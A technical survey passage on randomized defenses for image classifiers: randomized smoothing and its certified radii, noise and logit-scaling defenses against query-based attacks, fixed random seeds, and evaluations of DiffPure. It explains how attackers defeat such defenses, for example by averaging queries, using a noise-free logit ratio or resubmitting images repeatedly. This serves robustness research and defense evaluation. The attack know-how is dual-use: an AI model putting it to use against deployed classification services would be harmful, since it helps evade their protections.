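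### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

Many randomized defenses use randomness to make the attacker's task harder. Randomized smoothing uses it to define an average classifier with a provable distance between an input and the boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define the smoothed classifier g as

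$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In other words, g returns the class that f chooses most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. This is a majority vote over infinitely many noise draws.

Smoothing removes small pockets of error. Suppose the input is one-dimensional and f is correct everywhere except on an interval of width 0.1. An attacker can fool f by moving the input into that interval. With σ = 0.5, however, a noisy copy of any input lands in the interval at most 8% of the time, so g is correct everywhere.

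Randomized smoothing also removes small pockets of correct answers. If a class occupies only a narrow region, noise usually pushes its images into a neighboring class's region. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites earlier work showing that decision regions shrink under smoothing, which makes accuracy uneven across classes.

### Deriving the certified radius

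Let A be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x, and let p_A be the probability that f returns it. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A for every perturbation of x whose ℓ2 length is below a radius R, which depends only on σ and the class probabilities, including p_A.

With two classes, a fixed perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖, and g still outputs A if f outputs A on more than half of the shifted cloud. We know only that f outputs A on a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst case is the f with this p_A whose share of A outputs falls the most after the shift.

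Such an f places the other class where the shift increases the probability most, which is as far as possible in the direction of δ. Its boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. After the shift, this classifier answers A with probability

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

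which exceeds 1/2 exactly when

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With more than two classes, the radius is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. The simpler formula is still valid because p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, but it may give a smaller radius.

For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At the same σ, the radius is 0.13 for p_A = 0.6 and 1.16 for p_A = 0.99. According to Cohen and colleagues, when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

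The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or a random function. The general formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed without more information about f, because a classifier with the flat boundary used in the proof has the same class probabilities and fails just beyond that radius. A real network may be robust beyond it.

Random resizing has no comparable guarantee because it lacks the overlap that the proof relies on. Gaussian noise can turn an original image and its slightly perturbed copy into the same noisy image, with similar probability density. With resizing, two different images can have no resized versions in common, however close the images are. A network could then be right on every resized version of the original and wrong on every resized version of the copy, so a high p(x) does not certify that the network classifies nearby images correctly.

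### Estimating p_A from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their certification procedure first uses 100 draws to guess the most common class. It then takes 100,000 new draws, counts how many give that class, and calculates a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. The procedure returns the class and the radius if this bound is above 1/2, and abstains otherwise.

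Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of the draws agree. With 1,000 draws, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.87 and the radius is 0.56. With 100,000 draws, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 it would be if p_A were known to be 0.9.

Large radii require many draws even if f is never wrong. If all n draws agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is about 2.5σ with 1,000 draws and 3.8σ with 100,000.

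A separate prediction procedure returns a label without a radius and needs far fewer draws. It abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead of the runner-up. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the defense abstain with a perturbation inside the certified radius. For example, if σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and the perturbation has length 0.5, which is inside the radius of 0.64, the theorem guarantees only that A keeps about 61% of the votes. With 100 draws and two classes, the test requires at least 67 votes for one class, so in this worst case the defense would abstain about 87% of the time. With 1,000 draws, it would almost always answer A.

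### Certificates and failed attacks

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on accuracy against every attack within that radius, known or unknown. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can fall when someone finds a better attack, as happened with BaRT.

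Attacks on smoothed classifiers are still useful for measuring the gap between the two bounds. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, designed one such attack. A sampled majority vote gives PGD no gradient, since a tiny change to the image rarely changes a vote. They therefore replaced each vote with F_y, the probability that the network gives the correct class, and maximized

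$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_y(x+\delta+\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

This is the loss of the mean score. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximizing the mean of the losses instead and found it ineffective. Salman and colleagues explain that maximizing the mean of the losses leads to a perturbation that fools the base network despite the noise, while maximizing the loss of the mean directly targets the smoothed classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues later exploited the same difference against random transformations.

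Salman and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no backpropagation. It uses the identity

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\left[F_y(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}F_y(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

To estimate the gradient, the attacker adds random noise to the input, weights each noise pattern by the score it produces, and averages the results. This also works if F_y is a hard vote of 0 or 1, so a smoothed classifier has a usable gradient even if its base classifier has none. The attack was weak in practice, probably because the estimates varied too much between draws.

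The first attack was more useful for training. Salman and colleagues generated adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, added noise to them, and trained the base network on the results. Certified accuracy rose from 22% to 38% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. The certification method was unchanged, so the gains came from the base network, which gave the correct class more consistently under noise. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network helped noticeably less.

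On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of these new classifiers was higher than the accuracy of the earlier ones under attack. This is stronger evidence of progress than comparing two attack results, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is only an upper bound.

### Limits of the guarantee

Smoothing reduces clean accuracy because the network has to recognize images through heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean ones may not recognize noisy copies. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. Their ImageNet results show the trade-off:

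| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at the ℓ2 radii where this noise level did best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Certification is also slow. It took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Prediction with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image.

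The guarantee applies to ℓ2 perturbations, whereas many attacks on randomized defenses use the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 certificate can be converted to an ℓ∞ one, but the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees is much smaller. If each of d pixel values may change by ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation can reach ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. Salman and colleagues reached 68.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the much smaller ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Rotating or shifting an image can produce a perturbation far outside these limits, so such changes need separate certificates.

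Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates can give users a false sense of security. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change within a given distance of the input, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image. An adversarial image can also receive a certificate for its wrong label, and an attacker who can see certificates can avoid searching the regions they cover.

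These points limit how a defender can use a certificate, but they don't contradict the theorem. Suppose the defense certifies a submitted image to radius 0.64. If an attacker had moved the image by less than that, the original would have received the same label, so the attack would not have changed the label. To produce a certified adversarial image, an attacker must therefore move the original at least as far as the adversarial image's certified radius. In practice, the defender may not know how far an attacker is willing to move an image.

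### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent smoothing methods often remove the noise before classifying the image. The first part of their base classifier is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and the second part can be a strong network trained on ordinary images. The certificate remains valid because the theorem allows any base classifier.

The cleaned images still differ from natural ones because the diffusion model misjudges some of the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that produced especially misleading cleaned images and trained the classifier on those images. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of the same type of defense trained on randomly chosen noise.

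| ℓ2 radius | Trained on random noise | Trained on misleading noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 22% | 29% |

Clean accuracy was 79% for the version with the best results at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, and 68% for the one used at larger radii. These figures are much higher than those from 2019, partly because the classifier and the diffusion model are much larger than the original ResNet-50. They are also imprecise because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, which gives the 74% a margin of error of about nine points. They used 10,000 draws per image, and at radius 3.0, with σ = 1, an image could be certified only if at least 9,997 draws were classified the same way.

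On CIFAR-10, the new training method reached 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 22% for the original smoothing method. Salman and colleagues' method was still better at radii of 0.25 and 0.5. All the smoothing methods compared used a ResNet-110 classifier.

Using more votes within such a system can lower clean accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes a defense whose noise removal is random, so it can clean and classify each noisy copy several times and take a vote. Going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy. Voting makes the more likely label even more likely to win. With two classes, a copy that gets the correct label 90% of the time gets it 99% of the time after a vote of five, but one that gets it 40% of the time falls to 32%. Easy images can therefore get larger certified radii, while some difficult ones become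 misclassified.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by using networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, so the lead of the top class directly gives a certified radius. This guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't require thousands of draws. On ImageNet, the largest model reached 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, with 41.0% clean accuracy. That was eight points better than earlier networks of this kind, but far below the 64% from smoothing.

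*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for smoothing by calculating how noise affects a linear approximation of the network near the input. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a valid lower bound on p_A, so a radius calculated from an approximate network is guaranteed only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation error.

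## Noise against attackers who can only send queries

Most of the attacks described so far compute gradients by backpropagation, which requires access to the network. Users of a commercial classification service usually see only its outputs. A score-based attack uses the score returned for each class, while a label-only attack uses just the top class. Both submit many slightly different versions of an image, and researchers usually cap the number of queries at 1,000 to 10,000 per image.

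### Why small steps amplify noise

Let M(x) be the correct class's margin over its strongest rival, which the attacker wants to make negative. To measure how the margin changes in a random direction u, the attacker takes a small step μ and computes the finite difference

$$\frac{M(x+\mu u)-M(x)}{\mu}$$

Natural Evolution Strategies (NES), a common score-based attack, estimates the gradient by multiplying this slope by u and averaging over many directions.

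Suppose the defense adds independent noise e₁ and e₂, each with standard deviation s, to the two margins. The attacker then measures

$$\frac{M(x+\mu u)-M(x)}{\mu}+\frac{e_1-e_2}{\mu}$$

and the error has a standard deviation of √2·s/μ. If the true slope is 1, the step is 0.001 and s is 0.01, the error is about 14 times the slope, although noise this small would change few labels. As with noisy gradients, halving the error by averaging takes four times as many queries. Reducing it to the size of the slope takes 200 repetitions of both queries for a single direction.

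A white-box attacker avoids this problem because the added noise does not depend on the image and disappears when the attacker differentiates the margin.

An attacker limited to queries can also take larger steps. Making the step ten times as long reduces the error as much as making 100 times as many queries. But if the step is too long, the measured slope may differ from the slope at the image.

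Some attacks search without estimating a gradient. The Square attack changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps each change that lowers the margin. Noise makes it keep some changes that raise the margin and reject some that lower it.

### Noise on the input

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that adding a little random noise to each submitted image could neutralize most query-based attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) argued that earlier work had overestimated the protection from small noise by ignoring attackers who take larger steps.

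Their analysis shows that the defense depends on the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's step μ. If the margin is nearly linear around the image and the attacker's direction is Gaussian, the probability of misjudging whether a step helps is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}{\mu\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

when the attacker averages k repetitions. A value of 50% means that the answers are useless.

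| Noise divided by step (ν/μ) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 46% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% | 9% |

Qin and colleagues tested averaging on NES with ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, the values in the first row. With 10,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.05, averaging ten answers reduced NES's success on ImageNet from 23.8% to 21.9%. The attacker gained little accuracy per step and could take only a tenth as many steps. But averaging helped the Square attack, whose success on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.9% to 87.9% within the same number of queries.

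Qin and colleagues also tuned both the step size and the averaging, and NES then succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images at the same noise level. With the small step, it had succeeded on only 66%, even with ten times the usual number of queries. The two tests may have used different networks, but the difference suggests that much of the apparent robustness came from a poorly chosen step size.

They conclude from a theorem that averaging has a limited effect, because one term in their upper bound on the attack's error stays large for any number of repetitions. This does not follow, since the actual error can be smaller than the bound. With unlimited repetitions, the attacker would know the exact average scores and face a deterministic classifier.

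Larger noise protects better but lowers clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network on noisy images, which let them raise the noise scale ν to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the tuned Square attack succeeded 88.4% of the time against the original noise and 62.2% against the larger noise with fine-tuning. Adversarial training without noise held the rate to 50.1%, and adding noise to the adversarially trained network reduced it to 27.0%.

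### Noise on hidden features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added Gaussian noise to the activations of chosen hidden layers. In the linear approximation, the attacker's chance of misjudging a step becomes

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\nu\,\lVert\nabla_h M\rVert}{\mu\,\lVert\nabla_x M\rVert}\right)$$

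where ν is now the standard deviation of the noise on the features h. The noise works best in layers where the margin is sensitive to the features compared with its sensitivity to the input. On a CIFAR-10 network, this relative sensitivity rose after one gradient step towards an adversarial example. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the defense gets stronger as an attack proceeds, although one step is limited evidence about an attack that takes hundreds.

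Their analysis assumes that the noise leaves the network's mean output unchanged. Every adversarial example for the original network then also fools the noisy network's average output, so the noise makes these examples harder to find but does not remove any.

Feature noise can also disrupt label-only attacks. These attacks look for the shortest distance to the decision boundary by checking whether the label changes at a given point. Near the boundary, the margin is close to zero, so even small noise can flip the label and mislead the search.

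### Noise on the output

The simplest design changes only the scores the network returns. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to the class probabilities. On 100 ImageNet images, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the success of an NES-based attack from 100% to 73%, and a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced it to 2%.

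They also attacked the defense with ZOO, which estimates the slope for one pixel at a time. Averaging 10, 50 or 100 answers to the same query did not help, even with twice as many iterations, although averaging did let a white-box attacker overcome the noise. This fits the finite-difference formula, because when the step is tiny, 100 repetitions may be far too few.

Khan and colleagues also conclude that the error cannot average out, because ZOO's loss takes the logarithm of each noisy probability, which biases the average loss. However, the attacker can average the returned probabilities before taking the logarithm, which makes this bias shrink as the number of queries grows.

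Their formula for choosing a safe noise level mistakenly divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Suppose the top class leads its rival by 0.1 and the designer accepts a 1% chance that noise reverses their order. The correct limit on the standard deviation is 0.030, but the formula allows 0.147, which would reverse the order about 31% of the time.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) avoids this loss of accuracy by multiplying all the logits by one random positive number m, drawn anew for each query, which changes the scores but never their order. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a multiplier of 0.5 changes the first to 0.55, and a multiplier of 10 changes it to 0.98. An attacker comparing two images therefore cannot tell whether a score fell because of the perturbation or because of m.

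In this experiment, the Square attack targeted a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 0.05. When the model had no defense, the attack succeeded on every image, using 115 queries on average. The table gives the attack's success rate when the attacker averaged k answers per step.

| Defense | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
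| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 100 | 36.0% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 63.9% | 71.9% |
| Logit scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Output noise | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Feature noise | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

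The first three columns come from a test on 2,000 images with at most 1,000 attack steps, so the attacker with k = 10 could use ten times as many queries as the attacker with k = 1. The last two come from a separate test on 1,000 images, apparently with a limit of 10,000 queries. That limit allows only 100 steps at k = 100, which probably explains why the attack on input noise did worse at k = 100 than at k = 25.

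Logit scaling was the strongest defense in every column, but averaging weakened every defense. For the widest range of m, the attack's success rate rose from 42.5% at k = 10 to 75.7% at k = 25. That is a large increase for 2.5 times as much averaging, so the two tests may also have differed in other ways.

In another experiment, raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the attack's success against the widest range only from 44.5% to 46.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues took such results as a sign of genuine robustness, although this attack apparently did not average, and their test with k = 25 shows that an attacker can use the extra queries much better.

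An attacker may not need to average at all. Let z₁ be the logit of the correct class, z₂ that of its strongest rival and z₃ that of any third class. The random multiplier cancels in

$$\frac{mz_1-mz_2}{mz_1-mz_3}=\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

With logits of 3, 2 and −1, for example, this ratio is 1/4 for every m. It reaches zero exactly when the rival class's logit equals the correct class's, so a search attack could minimize this noise-free ratio. The paper's threat model gives the attacker the scaled logits, so the attacker can calculate the ratio from a single query. If the service returned only probabilities, the attacker could recover the differences between logits from the logarithms of those probabilities, unless rounding had turned the smaller ones into zeros. The adaptive attack that Dashtbani and colleagues ran against their defense only averaged its outputs.

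Wide ranges of m also make the scores less useful to honest users. With m between 0.5 and 1,000, about 99% of multipliers exceed 10, and many answers give the top class a probability close to one. An operator who accepts this much distortion could return only the label instead.

### Misleading scores without randomness

Attackers can weaken random defenses by averaging out the noise, so *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deterministic defense with systematic error. For each query, the defense looks for scores whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the top class unchanged and limiting the total change in the probabilities to 0.5. This adds about 15% to image classification time.

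With a limit of 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.3% under logit scaling and 80.5% under input noise.

The gradients that Javeri and colleagues measured do not fully explain this result. During Square attacks on CIFAR-10, the misleading gradient differed from the true one by about 25° to 28° on average. A small step along a gradient off by 28° still lowers the true margin 88% as fast as a step in the best direction. According to their theory, an angle of 28° would mislead a random search on about 16% of very small steps. The defense may disrupt larger steps more, because it solves a separate optimization problem for every image and the scores could jump between neighboring images.

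The adaptive tests were also poorly suited to the defense. One averaged ten answers and had a success rate of 24.0% on an ImageNet transformer, but the defense is deterministic, so the answers were identical and averaging them only wasted queries. The other used the Pendulum attack, which reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, and succeeded on 30.1% of images. The reported worst case of 30.1% is too low, because the ordinary Square attack had already reached 33.8% on the same network.

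Dashtbani and colleagues had designed Pendulum against an older deterministic defense that shapes the attacker's loss into a wave. Against that defense, it raised the Square attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. An attack designed for gradient confusion might have a similar effect.

### Labels and substitute models

A threat model can reasonably limit queries if the service charges for them or blocks suspicious accounts, but an attacker with more queries or a better method may still succeed. The attacker can also avoid the noisy scores by using only the predicted labels, or by building the perturbation on a substitute network and transferring it. The table shows which of these options each paper tested.

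| Defense | Averaging | Label-only attacks | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Noise Defense | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feature noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output randomization | Yes | No | No |
| Random Logit Scaling | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient confusion | Yes | No | No |

Logit scaling and gradient confusion never change the label the network predicts for an image. Label-only attacks therefore work as well as they do without the defense, though they usually need many more queries than score-based attacks. An adversarial image made on another model also fools the defended service exactly when it fools the undefended network.

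Qin and colleagues left out transfer attacks because an attacker can seldom obtain the training data needed for a good substitute model. The attackers who trained substitutes on BaRT's labels had some of its training images, so those tests do not show how well an attacker without any would do. But Khan and colleagues acknowledge that making queries less informative cannot stop transfer attacks, and that defending against them requires changing the model's design and training.

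## Repeated attempts and fixed random seeds

A randomized defense gives the attacker a new chance with every query. If the defense classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p, and each query uses independent random numbers, it classifies the image correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. With p = 0.9, it withstands 10 attempts 35% of the time and 50 attempts about 0.5% of the time. The attacker can resubmit the same image and only needs to see whether each attempt worked, without access to the model's internals.

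Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. A deterministic classifier doesn't have this weakness, because it always gives the same image the same answer. The researchers therefore made randomized defenses deterministic by fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random numbers. A defense that resets the seed before every query uses the same draw each time.

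Voting over many draws reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If there are two classes and a single draw is right 60% of the time, a vote over 101 draws is right 98% of the time. Even then, the defense withstands ten attempts only 81% of the time and 100 attempts only 12% of the time.

### What a fixed seed guarantees

A fixed-seed defense can do worse than the randomized version on some images, although Lucas and colleagues write their inequality as if it were at least as good on every image. With a fixed seed, the defense is either always right or always wrong on a given image. If the probability of being right is p = 0.9, one seed in ten makes the defense wrong on every attempt, whereas the randomized version would withstand ten attempts 35% of the time.

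The guarantee holds on average over seeds. Let q_d(x) be 1 if seed d gives image x the correct label and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_d\left[q_d(x)\right] = p(x) \ge p(x)^N$$

In the example, the fixed-seed version withstands any number of repeated attempts with 90% of seeds. A designer picks only one seed but uses it on many images, so lucky and unlucky outcomes will mostly average out, unless the seed is bad for many images at once.

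The guarantee also assumes that the attacker keeps submitting the same image and did not design it for that seed. An attacker facing a deterministic classifier can still try ten different perturbations, and an attacker who knows the seed can search directly for an image that the defense misclassifies.

### Repeated queries to a smoothed classifier

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated queries on randomized smoothing. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, shuffled the results and divided them into groups of n. The most common class in each group counted as one answer from the defense, so n = 100 gave 1,000 answers per image. They used these answers to estimate the chance of an error on a single query and then over repeated queries. For the fixed-seed version, they needed only one answer per image.

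The randomized version was less accurate than the fixed-seed version at every group size, including 100 copies, the number that the designers of smoothing had used for prediction. Its accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, while the fixed-seed version's accuracy stayed constant. The test images had no adversarial perturbations, so the experiment measured how often the noise alone causes at least one mistake. An attacker could cause more mistakes by first moving the image toward the average decision boundary, where single answers are less reliable.

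### Fixing the seed under a gradient attack

A fixed seed might still make a defense easier to attack with gradients. To test this, Lucas and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 against the original and fixed-seed versions of three defenses. The two versions of randomized smoothing were about equally robust with roughly five or more votes.

The second defense used an energy-based model, a network that classifies an image and scores how typical it is of the training data. The defense adds random noise and then adjusts the image in small steps to improve this score, which may remove the attacker's perturbation. It can do this several times in parallel and combine the results. With one, two or five parallel runs, the random and fixed-seed versions were almost equally robust at all four perturbation limits tested.

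The third defense, DiffPure, came from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It first mixes the submitted image x with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

Here a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 89.0% accuracy on clean images and 70.6% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 draws per gradient. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.2% under attack.

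Lucas and colleagues made DiffPure cycle through a fixed list of noise patterns and attacked it with the version of PGD included in AutoAttack. Accuracy was 67% with one pattern and 83% with two. With three, it reached 88%, matching the fully random defense.

With only one noise pattern, the attacker faces the same noise on every query, so variation in the noise can't explain the 67%. Lucas and colleagues attribute it to the denoising. If they are right, denoising accounts for about three quarters of the 88%.

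The other 21 points are probably due largely to a weak attack. Suppose an attacker targets one pattern and ignores the rest. The defense is right 67% of the time with the targeted pattern and at most 100% of the time with the others, so its average accuracy is at most 83.5% with two patterns and 89% with three. The measured accuracies, 83% and 88%, are within a point of these maximums. If the defense were right 89% of the time under the ignored patterns, as it was on clean images in the original paper, this crude attack would lower accuracy to about 78% with two patterns and 82% with three, beating the attack that Lucas and colleagues used. A careful attacker could do better by computing the exact average gradient over the two or three patterns.

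### Later attacks on DiffPure

Even the 67% depends on how accurately the attack computed gradients. Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure needs a lot of memory because it stores the results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This takes little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

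Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the denoising process with a similar one that has fewer steps and backpropagated directly through it. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced another attack on diffusion-based defenses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, varied the number of PGD steps and draws. All results in the table are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

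| Study | Attack | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, shorter denoising process | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, shorter denoising process | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack* | Its own attack | 46.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, one draw | 69.0% |
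| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps, ten draws | 56.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | 48.9% |

Liu and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that *ADBM* (2024) obtained a similar figure, 45.8%, using full gradients, many steps and many draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy is therefore probably no higher than about 46%, well below the 65.2% that it had seemed to beat. AutoAttack also seems to have been a poor choice for the seed experiment, since PGD with EOT was much stronger against DiffPure in the table.

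*TARO* (2026) reports that the DiffBreak attack reduced a variant of DiffPure to 0%. DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes designed to look natural instead of limiting the change in each pixel to 8/255, so this result is not comparable with those in the table.

### When the attacker knows the seed

DiffPure normally adds noise at the start and a little more at each denoising step. Nie and colleagues found that making the denoising deterministic reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.6% to 39.9%.

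Liu and colleagues separated the effects of the initial noise and the noise added later by telling the attacker the exact random numbers that the defense would use. A version with deterministic denoising lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew the initial noise, but a version with random denoising kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the later noise.

Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but its denoising steps are random too. They may have fixed only the initial noise, in which case the defense they called deterministic was still partly random. That possibility casts doubt on the 67% measured with one noise pattern.

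Liu and Wei fixed the noise in both stages and let the attacker use the same noise as the defense. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% with random noise to 23.7% with known noise. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

Purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64, so the robustness that remained did not come from restoring the original image. However, when Liu and Wei held the noise fixed, DiffPure moved similar images closer together, shrinking a small neighborhood to about a quarter of its radius. A perturbation therefore has less effect on the purified image.

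Liu and Wei attribute the difference between 71.9% and 23.7% to gradient masking. Masking certainly explains some of it, because an attacker using EOT lowered the 71.9% to 59.3% without knowing the noise, but part of the remaining gap may be real protection. Perturbations built for two different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.08, so an attacker who doesn't know the draw may have no single perturbation that works for most draws, even with accurate gradients. This would resemble the favorable case of choosing between two models at random, where the attacker can fool either one but not both.

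The 23.7% figure applies when an operator fixes the seed and has to assume that attackers will learn it. Removing the randomness can therefore make DiffPure much less robust, contrary to what the experiment with A-PGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, suggested. Attackers can still make repeated attempts against the randomized version, and none of these DiffPure figures include such attempts.

### The case for deterministic defenses and its limits

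Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible and testing a deterministic version of any defense that uses it. One reason is that a deterministic defense is easier to check. Its answer for any given input is either right or wrong, so an evaluator can search part of the input space by brute force.

Subspace Grid-sweep picks between one and six directions in the input space and tests a grid of points in the subspace they span. The largest grid, with nine values in each of six directions, has 531,441 points. The evaluator then runs PGD in the same subspace. If the grid search finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, the gradients are probably misleading.

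They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that other researchers had already shown to obfuscate gradients. Of the images that any search method could break on an undefended network, PGD found adversarial examples for 92% with one start and 100% with 20. On the defended network, it found them for only 63% with one start and 91% with 20, while the grid found them for 95%. The method can expose bad gradients, but it searches only six directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, so failing to find an adversarial example is weak evidence of robustness.

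Fixing the seed removes the noise that hinders attackers who can only send queries. These attackers don't have to learn the seed, because the defense now behaves like any other deterministic classifier. An adversarial image that works once will work every time, and on every copy of the product that uses the same seed.

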